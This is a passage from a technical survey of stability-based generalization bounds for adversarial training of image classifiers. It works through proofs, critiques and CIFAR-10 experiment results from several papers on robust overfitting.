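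The comparison with ordinary training also has a gap. In the construction, ε is smaller than α/√m. Moving the attack from one coordinate to another shifts the input by only √2·ε but rotates the gradient by 90 degrees, so the smooth clean loss must have a smoothness constant β of at least about 1/ε. The product αβ therefore exceeds √m, but Hardt and colleagues' bound for smooth losses requires it to be at most 2. Clean training on this loss may still be stable, but their bound does not prove it at this step size.

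For nonconvex losses, Xing and colleagues proved only an upper bound. With step sizes of at most c/t, the distance is at most of order (T/n)^q for some exponent q below 1, compared with T^q/n for ordinary training, so more data reduces the bound less than in ordinary training.

### The strongly concave case

Some minimax problems have no kinks. *Train simultaneously, generalize better* (Farnia and Ozdaglar, 2020) studied the stability of minimax learning problems, in which one player minimizes a loss and another maximizes it. Its main application was generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one network learns to generate images while a competing network learns to tell them from real ones.

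Their smooth case assumes that the inner problem is μ-strongly concave, meaning that the loss curves downward at a rate of at least μ in every direction the maximizing player can move. Applied to attacks on inputs, the argument has two steps. Strong concavity makes the worst input x*(θ) unique. If the gradients of the clean loss are also β-Lipschitz in θ and x together, the worst input can move only gradually:

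‖x*(θ₁) − x*(θ₂)‖ ≤ (β/μ)‖θ₁ − θ₂‖.

By Danskin's theorem, the gradient of the robust loss is the ordinary parameter gradient evaluated at x*(θ), so it changes by at most β√(1 + β²/μ²) times the change in θ. The robust loss is therefore smooth, and the nonconvex bound of order T^q/n applies with this larger constant in place of β. For β = 1, μ = 0.1 and step sizes of 1/t, the exponent q rises from 0.5 to about 0.91. Adversarial training would then be less stable than ordinary training, but only in degree.

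Neural networks do not meet the theorem's assumption that the loss is strongly concave in the input. A ReLU network's output is a linear function of the input within each of many small regions, and cross-entropy is convex in the outputs, so the loss is convex in the input within each region. Linear regression also violates the assumption, because (xθ − y)² is convex in x and its maximum is at one end of the allowed interval. This argument does not apply to networks with smooth activation functions, but a strongly concave loss would have only one local maximum in the perturbation ball, and Mądry and colleagues found many in trained networks.

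Farnia and Ozdaglar point out that without strong concavity the maximum is generally nonsmooth, and that their method gives no stability bound for an algorithm that fully solves the inner problem at each step. They prove a bound of order T^q/n when both players take one small gradient step at a time. Standard adversarial training instead computes a new attack from scratch each time an image comes up.

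Lei, Yang and colleagues (2021) add in *Stability and Generalization of Stochastic Gradient Methods for Minimax Problems* that the stability notion behind these results controls only a weak form of the generalization gap. The weak form averages over all training sets with the maximizing player's choice held fixed, whereas a real attacker responds to the trained model. This does not undermine the smoothness result, which concerns the robust loss itself. Lei and colleagues also obtained weak risk bounds of order 1/√n for nonsmooth problems, but these require the loss to be concave in the maximizing player's variable.

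### Injecting noise

Xing and colleagues proposed adding noise to avoid the kinks. At each step, their algorithm adds Gaussian noise to a copy of the parameters and to the training input, and computes the attack against this noisy pair. It then updates the original parameters using the gradient at the noisy ones, and projects the result back into a ball of fixed radius. In linear regression, the kinks occupy a thin set of parameter values, so a random shift is unlikely to land close to it.

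In the regression example, adding noise of standard deviation ξ to θ spreads the jump of 0.4 in the slope at θ = 1 over a range of parameter values. Averaged over the noise, the kink becomes a smooth bend that adds curvature of at most 0.4/(ξ√(2π)), which is about 1.6 for ξ = 0.1 and 16 for ξ = 0.01. For comparison, the clean loss has curvature 2. Less noise distorts the training problem less, but it leaves a sharper bend, which requires a smaller training step.

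Let p bound the probability that a noisy step lands too close to a kink, and let Δ bound the distance between the attack used and the exact one. If the step size is below a limit set by the smoothness away from the kinks, the expected distance between two runs is of order

(√p + 1/√n) · α√T + (Δ + 1/n + p) · αT.

When p is negligible and the attack is exact, the first term becomes α√(T/n), which is an improvement because it shrinks with n. But the theorem shows only that p tends to zero as n grows. The term pαT is not divided by n, so the bound is tighter than the noiseless one only if p is below roughly 1/√T, or 1% for T = 10,000. The noise also adds an error to the training loss, proportional to the size of the noise. The guarantee is weaker than uniform stability because it covers typical datasets, not all datasets.

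The theorem applies to linear regression, logistic regression and a smoothed hinge loss, with Gaussian inputs. Xing and colleagues described the Gaussian assumption as a convenience for the proof. They also proved a result for very wide two-layer networks that train only the hidden layer, on data from a linear model. In that result, the step sizes sum to log log n, which is about 2.4 for n = 50,000. In the schedule that Rice and colleagues used, the step sizes over the first 100 epochs sum to about 3,900.

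Xing and colleagues simulated linear regression to test whether noise makes the robust loss smoother in practice. They used 1,000 examples with ten input dimensions, ε = 2 and batches of 100. At each step, they estimated the smoothness constant by dividing the change in the gradient by the change in the parameters. Without noise, the estimate averaged 178.9 and its 99.9th percentile was 323. With noise of size 0.02, the average was 167.7 and the 99.9th percentile was 234. Noise therefore reduced the extremes much more than the average, as one would expect if it helps training avoid occasional kinks in the loss. The estimate is crude, though, because consecutive gradients also differ due to coming from different batches.

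They also trained a narrow 34-layer Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and repeated each run five times. The parameter noise had a trainable scale, and the input noise came from randomly cropping and flipping the images. The table gives accuracy under attack in percent.

| Method | Attack | Augmentation | Parameter noise | Robust training accuracy | Robust test accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
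| Adversarial training | ℓ2, 0.5 | no | no | 97.2 | 55.5 | 41.7 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ2, 0.5 | yes | no | 72.5 | 52.7 | 19.8 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ2, 0.5 | yes | yes | 69.3 | 54.7 | 14.6 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | no | no | 75.5 | 37.1 | 38.5 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | yes | no | 50.5 | 36.2 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training | ℓ∞, 8/255 | yes | yes | 47.9 | 37.6 | 10.3 |
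| TRADES | ℓ2, 0.5 | no | no | 91.4 | 51.6 | 39.9 |
| TRADES | ℓ2, 0.5 | yes | no | 67.6 | 57.0 | 10.6 |
| TRADES | ℓ2, 0.5 | yes | yes | 65.9 | 61.5 | 4.4 |

The gap between training and test accuracy narrowed every time. In ordinary adversarial training, it narrowed almost entirely because training accuracy fell, while test accuracy changed by no more than about three points. This fits the aim Xing and colleagues described, which was a smaller gap without a loss of test performance. Test accuracy improved substantially only with TRADES, where it rose by about ten points.

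Most of the improvement came from cropping and flipping, which differ greatly from the small Gaussian noise in the theorem. They give the network more varied images to fit, which would narrow the gap even if the loss were smooth. The table also reports one accuracy per run instead of comparing the best checkpoint with the last, so it does not show whether noise prevents the late decline in robust test accuracy.

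### Attack accuracy and the choice of norm

The same theory implies that a more accurate attack gives a better stability bound. Let L_z be the Lipschitz constant of the parameter gradient with respect to the input. If each attack lies within Δ of an exact one, the gradient in each run can be off by up to L_zΔ, and the two errors can point in opposite directions. Even a step on a shared example can then push the runs apart by up to 2αL_zΔ. Over T steps, this adds a term of order L_zΔαT to the upper bound, and more data does not reduce that term.

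A larger upper bound does not necessarily mean a less stable algorithm. Ordinary training, for example, is equivalent to adversarial training with an attack that leaves every input unchanged and so has an error of up to ε. By this formula, its bound should be worse than that of exact adversarial training, yet Xing and colleagues themselves argue that ordinary training is more stable.

Their experiments modestly support the claim. In linear regression, they corrupted the exact attack with random noise and repeated each run 100 times. The average generalization gap rose from 0.085 to 0.088 at ε = 0.2, and from 0.063 to 0.068 at ε = 0.4. The standard deviation between repeats was nearly 0.2, so each average has a standard error of about 0.02, and these differences could easily be due to chance. The increase in robust test loss at ε = 0.4, from 4.929 to 4.940, is clearer because the loss varied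 much less between repeats.

On CIFAR-10, Xing and colleagues compared a single-step gradient attack with five-step PGD across a range of ℓ2 radii, testing each model with the attack used to train it. Among models with robust training accuracy of 70 to 80%, the single-step attack sometimes produced a much larger generalization gap. But changing the radius changed the training accuracy, so models with similar training accuracy may have been trained at different radii.

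In Farnia and Ozdaglar's GAN experiments, by contrast, more maximization steps made generalization worse. With one maximization step per minimization step, training and test performance stayed close on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a set of face photographs. With 100, a considerable gap opened after 30,000 iterations. These results do not strictly conflict with those for adversarial training, because the maximizing player in a GAN is a network that learns from the training data, whereas an attack on an image starts afresh each time. Still, the GAN results are a reason not to assume that accurate inner maximization is stabilizing in general.

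Xing and colleagues also concluded that ℓ∞ attacks are generally less stable than ℓ2 attacks. For linear regression with several inputs, the robust loss is (|θ·x − y| + ε‖θ‖)², where ‖θ‖ is the Euclidean norm for an ℓ2 attack and the sum of absolute values for an ℓ∞ attack. The Euclidean norm has a kink only at θ = 0, while the sum of absolute values has one wherever any coordinate is zero, a far larger set that is harder to avoid by adding noise. In d dimensions, the chance of landing within a small distance ζ of these kinks is of order (ζ/ξ)^d for ℓ2 and 1 − (1 − ζ/ξ)^d for ℓ∞. With d = 10 and ζ/ξ = 0.1, these are 10⁻¹⁰ and 0.65.

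The geometric argument holds for linear models, but the evidence from neural networks is unclear. In the table above, the gap without augmentation is slightly smaller for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2. Rice and colleagues saw a larger late decline under ℓ∞ on CIFAR-10, but their ℓ∞ radius also allowed much larger perturbations. Changing every pixel value by that radius, 8/255, gives a perturbation with a Euclidean length of about 1.74, more than three times their ℓ2 radius of 128/255.

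### Objections

The main weakness of the account is that its bound, a function of α, T, n and L, can depend on the perturbation radius ε only through L, which does not go to zero with ε. As ε shrinks to zero, the robust loss approaches the clean loss, whose stability bound is of order LαT/n. But the bound for adversarial training stays at order Lα√T for every positive ε, and drops only when ε is exactly zero.

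In the regression example, the jump in slope is 4ε|y|, which is only 0.004|y| at ε = 0.001. The proof nevertheless allows every gradient difference to be as large as 2L. The lower bound does not justify this for a given loss, because it shows only that training is unstable for some combination of loss and radius. Wei and colleagues found in experiments that the late decline depends on the radius. The natural way to fix the proof is to assume approximate smoothness, which limits how far the gradient can jump.

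ReLU networks also have kinks under ordinary training, so a worst-case theory of nonsmooth losses gives no reason to expect ordinary training to be stable either. Yet ordinary networks rarely deteriorate when trained for longer. Xing and colleagues were aware of this complication, and in their CIFAR-10 experiments they replaced the ReLU's gradient with that of a smooth function.

This bound matches the timing of robust overfitting even less well than the smooth convex bound did. With varying step sizes, its leading term is proportional to the square root of the sum of squared step sizes. This square root grows by only about 0.25% after the first learning rate drop in Rice and colleagues' schedule. The bound also doesn't match the effect of more data well. Its leading term no longer depends on n once training has completed a pass over the data, yet in Wang and colleagues' experiments, extra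 images nearly eliminated the decline.

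## The view that instability grows with the perturbation radius

The bound of Xing and colleagues stays large no matter how small the perturbation radius ε is. Xiao and colleagues corrected this by showing that the gradient's largest possible jump at a kink is proportional to ε. Their stability bound therefore grows with ε and approaches the bound for ordinary training as ε goes to zero.

### Approximate smoothness

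They assumed that the clean loss g is L-Lipschitz in θ and that its parameter gradient changes gradually with both the parameters and the input:

‖∇g(θ₁; x) − ∇g(θ₂; x)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ and ‖∇g(θ; x₁) − ∇g(θ; x₂)‖ ≤ L_z‖x₁ − x₂‖.

The distance between x₁ and x₂ is in the norm that limits the attack. A loss h is η-approximately β-smooth if, for all θ₁ and θ₂,

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + η.

When η = 0, this condition is ordinary smoothness. At the other extreme, every L-Lipschitz loss satisfies it with η = 2L, because two gradients of length at most L differ by at most 2L.

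The robust loss satisfies it with η = 2L_zε, by a lemma that Xiao and colleagues credit to Liu, Salzmann and colleagues (2020). Let x₁ be the worst input for θ₁ and x₂ the worst input for θ₂, both within ε of the same training image. The gradient of the robust loss is the clean gradient at the worst input, so the triangle inequality gives

‖∇h(θ₁) − ∇h(θ₂)‖ ≤ ‖∇g(θ₁; x₁) − ∇g(θ₂; x₁)‖ + ‖∇g(θ₂; x₁) − ∇g(θ₂; x₂)‖ ≤ β‖θ₁ − θ₂‖ + L_z‖x₁ − x₂‖.

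Two points in a ball of radius ε are at most 2ε apart, which completes the proof.

In the earlier regression example, with x = y = 1 and ε = 0.1, the formula is exact at θ = 0 and slightly too large at θ = 1. At θ = 0 the parameter gradient 2x(xθ − y) equals −2x, so it changes at a rate of 2 as x moves. The formula gives η = 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4, which equals the jump in slope at that kink. At θ = 1 the rate reaches 2.4 within the attacker's range, so the formula gives 0.48, while the actual jump is 0.4.

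The theorem needs a single L_z that covers all parameters and inputs, an assumption that is harder to justify. A ReLU network has no finite L_z, because a slight change to the image can switch a unit on and make the parameter gradient jump. Xiao and colleagues defend the assumption by citing results that very wide networks are nearly smooth, and suggest using smooth activation functions to lower L_z. L_z also depends on the attack's norm. For CIFAR images, which have 3,072 input values, it can be up to √3072 ≈ 55 times as large under ℓ∞ as under ℓ2.

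The proof of the lemma also doesn't require x₁ and x₂ to be the worst inputs, only that both lie in the ball, so the same inequality holds for the gradients that a weak attack produces. For attacks within Δ of the exact one, Xiao and colleagues replace ε with ε + Δ in their bound for convex losses. Since Δ is at most 2ε, this at most triples the term in ε.

### The recursion

The stability proof again follows two runs on neighbouring datasets. Suppose both take a step on the same example from parameters u and v, and let d = ‖∇h(u) − ∇h(v)‖. For a convex, η-approximately β-smooth loss, Xiao and colleagues proved that

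⟨∇h(u) − ∇h(v), u − v⟩ ≥ (1/β) · max(0, d − η)².

When η = 0, this is the inequality that kept the runs together in ordinary training. When η > 0, the gradients can differ by up to η without pulling the runs towards each other. If d ≤ η, the step adds at most αη to the distance between the runs, by the triangle inequality. If d > η and α ≤ 1/β, the inner product offsets the excess, so the distance again grows by at most αη.

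A step on the differing example still adds at most 2αL, and SGD draws that example with probability 1/n. Together,

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ E[δₜ] + αη + 2αL/n.

Summing over the steps and multiplying by L gives the main result:

expected robust generalization gap ≤ L(η + 2L/n) · Σαₜ.

At ε = 0, this bound is the same as Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training. For ε > 0, it has an extra term, LηΣαₜ, that more data does not reduce. This term is larger than the original one when η exceeds 2L/n, which is 0.00004 for L = 1 and the CIFAR-10 training set.

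Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Stable Algorithms for Adversarial Training and Beyond*, take the extra term to suggest that robust test error rises with T even with infinitely many training examples. This can't be true of the gap, because the two runs are identical until SGD draws the differing example, which happens within T steps with probability at most T/n. For a loss between 0 and B, the gap is therefore at most BT/n, which goes to zero as n grows with T fixed. The extra term can matter only once T is a substantial fraction of n.

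### Square-root or linear growth

Xiao and colleagues also proved a lower bound. For some convex, η-approximately smooth loss and some pair of neighbouring datasets, the expected distance between the runs is at least of order

ηα√T + LαT/n.

They reused the construction of Bassily and colleagues, in which one odd example sets off a series of perpendicular steps. They multiplied the loss on the common examples by η, so each step has length αη and T steps cover a distance of about αη√T.

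This loss is not a robust loss, because its examples are the labels 0 and 1, which leaves no input to perturb, and η is a factor in front of the formula instead of a consequence of ε. The theorem therefore shows that approximate smoothness alone cannot rule out growth like √T, but it does not show that adversarial training produces such growth. The construction of Xing and colleagues does involve a real attack. Multiplying its loss by a small factor shrinks the gradient jumps and the distance between the runs in proportion, which gives the right dependence on η. But the construction still needs a step size far above the limit α ≤ 1/β that the upper bound assumes.

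Each step in the proof also uses the whole training set, so the example that differs between the two training sets affects training from the first step. For SGD, the first term needs the extra factor min{1, T/n} from Xing and colleagues' version.

The published results leave a gap between √T and T in the term that depends on ε. The linear upper bound becomes looser than the general bound for nonsmooth losses once √T exceeds roughly 4L/η. With L = 1 and η = 0.04, this happens after about 10,000 steps.

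For convex losses, a small change to the proof closes the gap. Xiao and colleagues tracked the growth of the distance at each step, but tracking its square is more economical. By their own inequality, the squared distance after a step on a shared example is at most

‖u − v‖² − (2α/β) · max(0, d − η)² + α²d².

If α ≤ 1/β, this is never more than ‖u − v‖² + 2α²η², with the worst case at d = 2η. The squares add up to 2α²η²T over T steps, and the steps on the differing example contribute at most 2αL each, so

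E[δ_T] ≤ √2 · ηα√T + 2LαT/n.

This bound matches the lower bound up to constants. It has the same form as the bound for general nonsmooth losses, except that the size of the gradient jumps replaces L in the first term. That term still does not shrink as n grows.

### Strongly convex and nonconvex losses

If the robust loss is μ-strongly convex, each step on a shared example shrinks the distance by a factor of 1 − αμ and adds at most αη. The distance levels off, and the gap is at most

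Lη/μ + 2L²/(μn)

for any number of steps. Xiao and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting would disappear under strong convexity, though adversarial training would still do worse than ordinary training by an amount of order η. Weight decay makes a convex loss strongly convex, but only weakly. They used a weight decay of 0.0005, and at a step size of 0.01 the distance would take about 1/(αμ) = 200,000 updates to level off. That is more than 500 epochs in batches of 128.

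For a nonconvex loss, a step on a shared example can multiply the distance by 1 + αβ and add αη. With step sizes of at most c/t and a loss between 0 and B, the argument about when SGD first draws the differing example gives

gap ≤ Bt₀/(n − 1) + ((2L² + Lηn)/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

Here t₀ is a number of initial steps, which can be set to any value up to n in the proof. Setting t₀ = 1 gives growth of order T^(βc). The main theorem of 2022 uses c = 1/β, so the bound grows linearly in T. The 2024 paper instead quotes the earlier result as order εT^q + T^q/n with q between 0 and 1. This follows from the general theorem in the 2022 appendix, with q = βc, but only for step sizes with c below 1/β. In Hardt and colleagues' bound for ordinary training, the exponent is βc/(βc + 1), which is below 1 for every c.

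The appendix also obtains this smaller exponent while T is below a certain multiple of n. In that range, the term that depends on ε is of order

η^(1/(1 + βc)) · (T/n)^(βc/(1 + βc)).

It shrinks if n grows while T stays fixed, but not if the number of passes T/n stays fixed.

### From the bound to robust overfitting

To explain the late decline in robust test accuracy, Xiao and colleagues added the optimization error to the gap. For a convex loss and a fixed step size, they bound the excess risk by

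LηαT + 2L²αT/n + D²/(αT) + L²α,

where D is the distance from the starting point to the minimizer. The last three terms also apply to ordinary training. The third falls as training continues, and the second stays small if n is large. In their account, robust overfitting begins when the extra term LηαT outgrows the rest, an argument they also use to derive a best time to stop and to justify cyclic learning rates and weight averaging.

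Replacing the extra term with √2 · Lηα√T doesn't change this account, because the term still grows without limit with T, only more slowly. The term 2L²αT/n also grows without limit, which is a harder problem. Read the same way, the bound predicts that ordinary training will eventually overfit too, only later. The account therefore requires η to be much larger than 2L/n, but Xiao and colleagues did not measure L_z or L in a trained network.

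They tested how the decline depends on ε and T by training PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, with ε = 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 on the 0-to-255 scale. They kept the learning rate constant at 0.01 to match the theory. Robust test accuracy fell faster at larger radii, which is consistent with the bound. Because the learning rate never changed, these runs are also further evidence that robust overfitting does not need a drop in the learning rate.

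The match with the predicted rates is much looser. Xiao and colleagues report that the decline was close to linear in T at ε = 2 and closer to √T at large radii, and they leave the reason open. They give no fitted exponents or error bars. The bound also limits a difference in loss and counts steps from the start of training, whereas the observed decline is in accuracy and starts from a later peak. Because accuracy cannot fall indefinitely, a roughly linear decline that begins to flatten may look like √T.

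The sharper convex bound might explain the pattern, although neural networks are not convex. Its √T term is proportional to ε and its linear term does not depend on ε, so the linear term makes up more of the total at small radii. But ordinary training has the same linear term and rarely shows such a decline.

These runs also use radii only up to just above 8/255. At larger radii, the decline that Wei and colleagues measured shrinks in absolute terms, which a bound that increases with ε does not predict.

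### Bringing in the data distribution

Uniform stability has to hold for every dataset, so these bounds give the same value for easy and difficult data. Wang, Liu and Gao (2024), in *Data-Dependent Stability Analysis of Adversarial Training*, replaced uniform stability with on-average stability, which averages over training sets and test points drawn from the real distribution. The swap argument still works because it needs only this average.

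For convex losses and a constant step size α ≤ 1/β, they proved that during a single pass over the data the gap is at most

LηαT + (2LαT/n) · ((1 + √2)σ + 2√(ηL)) + (4L/n) · √(αrT).

Here σ² bounds the variance of the stochastic gradient, and r is the gap between the robust population risk at initialization and its minimum. The improvement comes from the step on the differing example. Hardt and colleagues assume that the gradient at that step may always have length L, while Wang, Liu and Gao use the length it can have on average. The gap r helps to limit this length, because steps with a long average gradient reduce the risk, and the total reduction cannot exceed r by much.

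The leading term, LηαT, is the same as in Xiao and colleagues' bound. The data distribution affects only terms that are divided by n, so this theorem refines the part of the bound that resembles ordinary training. It does not explain why some data would make the jumps in the gradient less harmful.

Their nonconvex theorem brings the data into the ε term as well. For steps of size c/t, the bound is

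((1 + 1/(cb))/n) · (2cL² + ncηL)^(1/(1 + cb)) · (R̄T)^(cb/(1 + cb)).

R̄ is the expected robust risk of the trained model, and b is an effective curvature that is at most β and depends on the average curvature at initialization. A starting point in a flat region therefore gives a better guarantee. Wang, Liu and Gao state that for one pass, with T ≈ n, the bound falls like n^(−1/(1 + cb)). This is true only if η = 0, because for any positive η the factor ncηL grows with n and cancels the decrease, so the bound tends to a constant.

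The proof has two further weaknesses. It requires c to be at most 1/(8(β ln T)²), which is about 0.001 for β = 1 and T = 50,000, so the step sizes over the whole pass add up to only about 0.012. It also treats the second derivative of the robust loss as that of the clean loss at the worst input, which ignores how the worst input moves as the parameters change. In a linear classifier under an ℓ2 attack, for example, the attack reduces the margin by ε‖θ‖, and the curvature of that term comes entirely from this movement. The robust loss also has no second derivative at its kinks.

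A version for several passes again uses β instead of b. Its only data-dependent factor is still the robust risk of the trained model.

In experiments with ResNet-18, Wang, Liu and Gao varied ε from 0 to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and Tiny-ImageNet. The robust generalization gap increased with ε and was already large at 2/255. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, the gap grew throughout training, including the first 100 epochs, when robust test accuracy was still rising. This steady growth fits a bound that increases with T, but the bound doesn't explain why robust test accuracy starts to decline at epoch 100.

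Their more distinctive experiment used data poisoning, in which an attacker adds small perturbations to the training images before training. They applied several kinds of poison, each limited to 8/255 per pixel, to CIFAR-10 and ran adversarial training with ε = 4/255. They poisoned the test images too, so that both sets came from the same altered distribution. The effective poisons narrowed the robust generalization gap. On CIFAR-100, strengthening one poison lowered robust test accuracy and narrowed the gap further.

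A uniform-stability bound stays the same under poisoning because its constants cover every possible image. The experiment is therefore good evidence that such a bound omits something important about the data. It is weaker evidence for the particular data-dependent formula, because for most of the poisons Wang, Liu and Gao used the training and test images together to train the model that generates the perturbations. This can give both sets the same easily learned patterns, which would narrow the gap under almost any theory.

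### Training across a network of agents

Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the convex analysis to K agents that each hold N examples and do not share them. Diffusion here means that parameters spread through a network. At each step, every agent computes an attack on one of its own examples, takes a gradient step, and then averages its parameters with those of its neighbours.

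Averaging cannot increase the largest distance between corresponding agents in two runs, so the earlier recursion carries over. The gap for each agent, measured against the data of all agents together, is at most

2L · (L_zε + L/(KN)) · Σαₜ.

This is the single-machine bound with n = KN. Adding agents shrinks only the second term, not the term in ε.

Hosseini and colleagues tested the bound with logistic regression on synthetic data. Ten agents each had ten examples with 200 features, and the attack used the ℓ2 norm. Over 15 trials, the gap grew with both ε and T. Agents in a fully connected network had smaller gaps than isolated agents. The bound does not capture this difference because it does not depend on how the agents are connected.

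These simulations are weak evidence for the proposed mechanism. With logistic loss and an ℓ2 attack, the robust loss is smooth everywhere except at θ = 0, yet the gap still grew with ε, so something other than jumps in the gradient can produce this trend.

### Training on random perturbations

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared adversarial training with methods designed for probabilistic robustness, the probability that a prediction stays correct under a random perturbation. One such method, corruption training, adds random noise to each image. Another minimizes the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst fraction of sampled perturbations.

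For adversarial training, they derived a version of the nonconvex bound for networks with cross-entropy loss, and it still contains the term that does not vanish with n. In their main theorem, the jump size stays positive as ε goes to zero. The proof in their appendix multiplies part of the jump by the largest change an attack can make to the predicted probabilities. This factor goes to zero with ε, but the theorem replaces it with a constant.

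They also state that the corruption training and CVaR objectives are smooth and that the extra term therefore disappears. This is correct for corruption training if the clean loss is smooth. The noise does not depend on the parameters, so two runs can use the same noisy image, and the loss on it has no new kinks. The proof for CVaR fails because it bounds the difference between two gradients by a constant, whereas smoothness requires a bound proportional to the distance between the parameters. The training algorithm ignores every perturbation whose loss is below a threshold, so a perturbation whose loss crosses the threshold can change the gradient by up to L.

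The table gives their results for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, in percent. Each gap is training performance minus test performance. Noise robustness is the average probability that a correctly classified image stays correctly classified under uniform noise of radius 0.03, which is close to 8/255. Adversarial logit pairing is adversarial training with a penalty on the difference between the predictions for the clean and attacked images.

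| Training method | Robust test accuracy, 20-step PGD | Gap | Noise robustness, test | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 97.6 | 6.2 |
| Corruption training | 0.05 | 0.04 | 99.1 | 4.8 |
| CVaR | 33.5 | 1.1 | 98.7 | 3.9 |
| Adversarial training (PGD) | 49.5 | 25.0 | 99.6 | 11.4 |
| TRADES | 53.2 | 16.1 | 99.6 | 10.3 |
| Adversarial logit pairing | 54.1 | 8.4 | 99.3 | 5.3 |

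Zhang, Wang and colleagues present the small gaps of corruption training and CVaR as support for their theory. Under PGD, corruption training has a small gap only because the model has almost no robust accuracy on either the training or the test set. CVaR's apparent advantage over corruption training does not hold under stronger attacks, which reduce its accuracy to zero. The comparison of noise robustness is fairer because every method scores above 97%. The gap there is still more than twice as large for PGD adversarial training as for corruption training or CVaR.

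The last row is more interesting for robust generalization, because logit pairing narrowed the gap under PGD by two thirds while raising robust test accuracy. It also lowered clean accuracy from 83.8% to 74.0%. Zhang, Wang and colleagues explain the narrower gap with a theorem in which the jump in the gradient can shrink if attacks change the predicted probabilities less. However, they define that change as the maximum over all possible parameters, which no training penalty can reduce. The explanation would need a bound that depends only on the parameters reached during training.

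## The view that the attack algorithm is the source of instability

Xiao and colleagues derive a stability bound that is the same for every attack within the perturbation ball, even one that leaves images unchanged. Tian and Mao objected that networks trained against different attacks generalize very differently. They attribute instability to the procedure that computes the attack, especially the sign function in sign-PGD.

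### Expansiveness

Training and testing can use different attacks, so Tian and Mao gave each its own symbol. Let π(θ; x, y) be the input that the training attack produces from the example (x, y) at parameters θ, and let J(θ; x, y) be the input that the evaluation attack produces. The loss under evaluation is

h_J(θ; z) = g(θ; J(θ; x, y), y).

This is the robust loss if J always finds the worst input in the ball, and the ordinary loss if J leaves the image unchanged. In most experiments J is sign-PGD.

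The expansiveness of an attack measures how far the attacked input can move when the parameters change. For a threshold c ≥ 0,

q_c(J) = sup ‖J(θ₁; x, y) − J(θ₂; x, y)‖ / ‖θ₁ − θ₂‖,

where the supremum runs over all examples and all pairs of parameters more than c apart. At c = 0 this is the Lipschitz constant of the attack. The threshold is there for attacks that jump. In the earlier regression example, the worst input jumps from 0.9 to 1.1 as θ passes 1. Two parameter values on either side of 1 can be as close as one likes, so q₀ is infinite, but at c = 0.01 the ratio cannot exceed 0.2/0.01 = 20.

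The same reasoning bounds the expansiveness of every attack. Two points in an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε are at most 2ε√d apart in Euclidean distance, where d is the number of input values, so q_c ≤ 2ε√d/c. Tian and Mao defend the threshold c by arguing that extremely small parameter differences do not arise in practice.

### The stability bound

Consider again two runs on neighbouring datasets that take a step on the same example, from parameters u and v. Their gradients differ by at most

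β‖u − v‖ + L_z‖π(u; x, y) − π(v; x, y)‖.

Xiao and colleagues replaced the second distance with the diameter of the ball, which is a constant. Tian and Mao replace it with q_c(π)‖u − v‖. In their recursion a shared example can only multiply a separation that already exists:

E[δₜ₊₁] ≤ (1 + αβ + αL_z q_c(π)) · E[δₜ] + 2αL/n.

All separation then goes back to the differing example, whose contribution carries a factor of 1/n, and so the whole bound carries it too. For step sizes α ≤ 1/β, they simplify the result to

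E[δ_T] ≤ (2L/(nβ)) · Σₜ (2 + L_z q_c(π)/β)ᵗ,

with t running from 0 to T. If the clean loss is convex in θ, a 1 replaces the 2. If it is μ-strongly convex and q_c(π) is below μ/(2L_z), the sum converges and E[δ_T] is at most 4L/(n(μ − 2L_z q_c(π))) for any number of steps.

The constant c in these formulas is the smallest nonzero distance between the two runs at any step. Tian and Mao concede that this choice may be overly pessimistic. For an attack that jumps, q_c can be as large as 2ε√d/c, so a very small c makes the base of the powers very large.

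The evaluation attack enters when the bound on parameters becomes a bound on loss. Let L_x be the Lipschitz constant of the clean loss in the input. For any threshold c′,

gap ≤ (L + L_x q_c′(J)) · E[δ_T] + L_x · 2ε√d · P(δ_T < c′).

The first term covers runs that end at least c′ apart. For closer runs, the definition of expansiveness gives no bound, so the proof allows for the attacked input moving across the whole ball. If J has a finite Lipschitz constant, setting c′ = 0 removes the last term, and for fixed T the gap falls like 1/n. Tian and Mao present this as the main advance on Xiao and colleagues, whose bound has a term that does not shrink as n grows.

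### Where the sign function comes in

One PGD step moves the input by κG(∇ₓg), where G is the sign function in sign-PGD and the identity in the raw-gradient version. Suppose G has Lipschitz constant s, and the input gradient changes by at most β_x per unit change in x. Per unit change in θ it changes by at most L_z, since that constant bounds the same mixed second derivative as before. Starting K steps from the same image with two different parameter vectors then gives

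q₀(π) ≤ (L_z/β_x) · [(1 + κsβ_x)ᴷ − 1].

The raw gradient has s = 1. A smooth approximation of the sign function, tanh(γa), has s = γ and gets closer to the sign function as γ grows (γ here sets the curve's sharpness and is unrelated to the stability constant). With ten steps of κ = 2/255 and the other constants equal to 1, the bound is 0.08 for the raw gradient, 1.1 for γ = 10, about 330 for γ = 100 and about 3 billion for γ = 1,000. The sign function itself has no finite s, because when a gradient coordinate changes from slightly negative to slightly positive, the pixel's value after that step shifts by 2κ, however small the parameter change that caused it.

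Under sign-PGD evaluation, then, c′ = 0 is not available. Tian and Mao let c′ shrink like 1/√n instead, which sends the first term of the bound to zero but leaves the second. If the runs never end more than M apart, the gap for large n is below

(1 − E[δ_T]/M) · L_x · 2ε√d,

up to an arbitrarily small remainder, with E[δ_T] taken at its largest over neighbouring datasets. CIFAR-10 has d = 3,072, so at ε = 8/255 the factor 2ε√d is about 3.5. When training is stable and the bracket is close to 1, the bound says something about a loss between 0 and 1 only if L_x is below about 0.29.

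The formula gets worse as training becomes more stable, because the bracketed term rises as E[δ_T] falls. Tian and Mao think this tension reveals an intrinsic difficulty of generalizing under sign-PGD, but they allow that the true generalization gap may still vanish.

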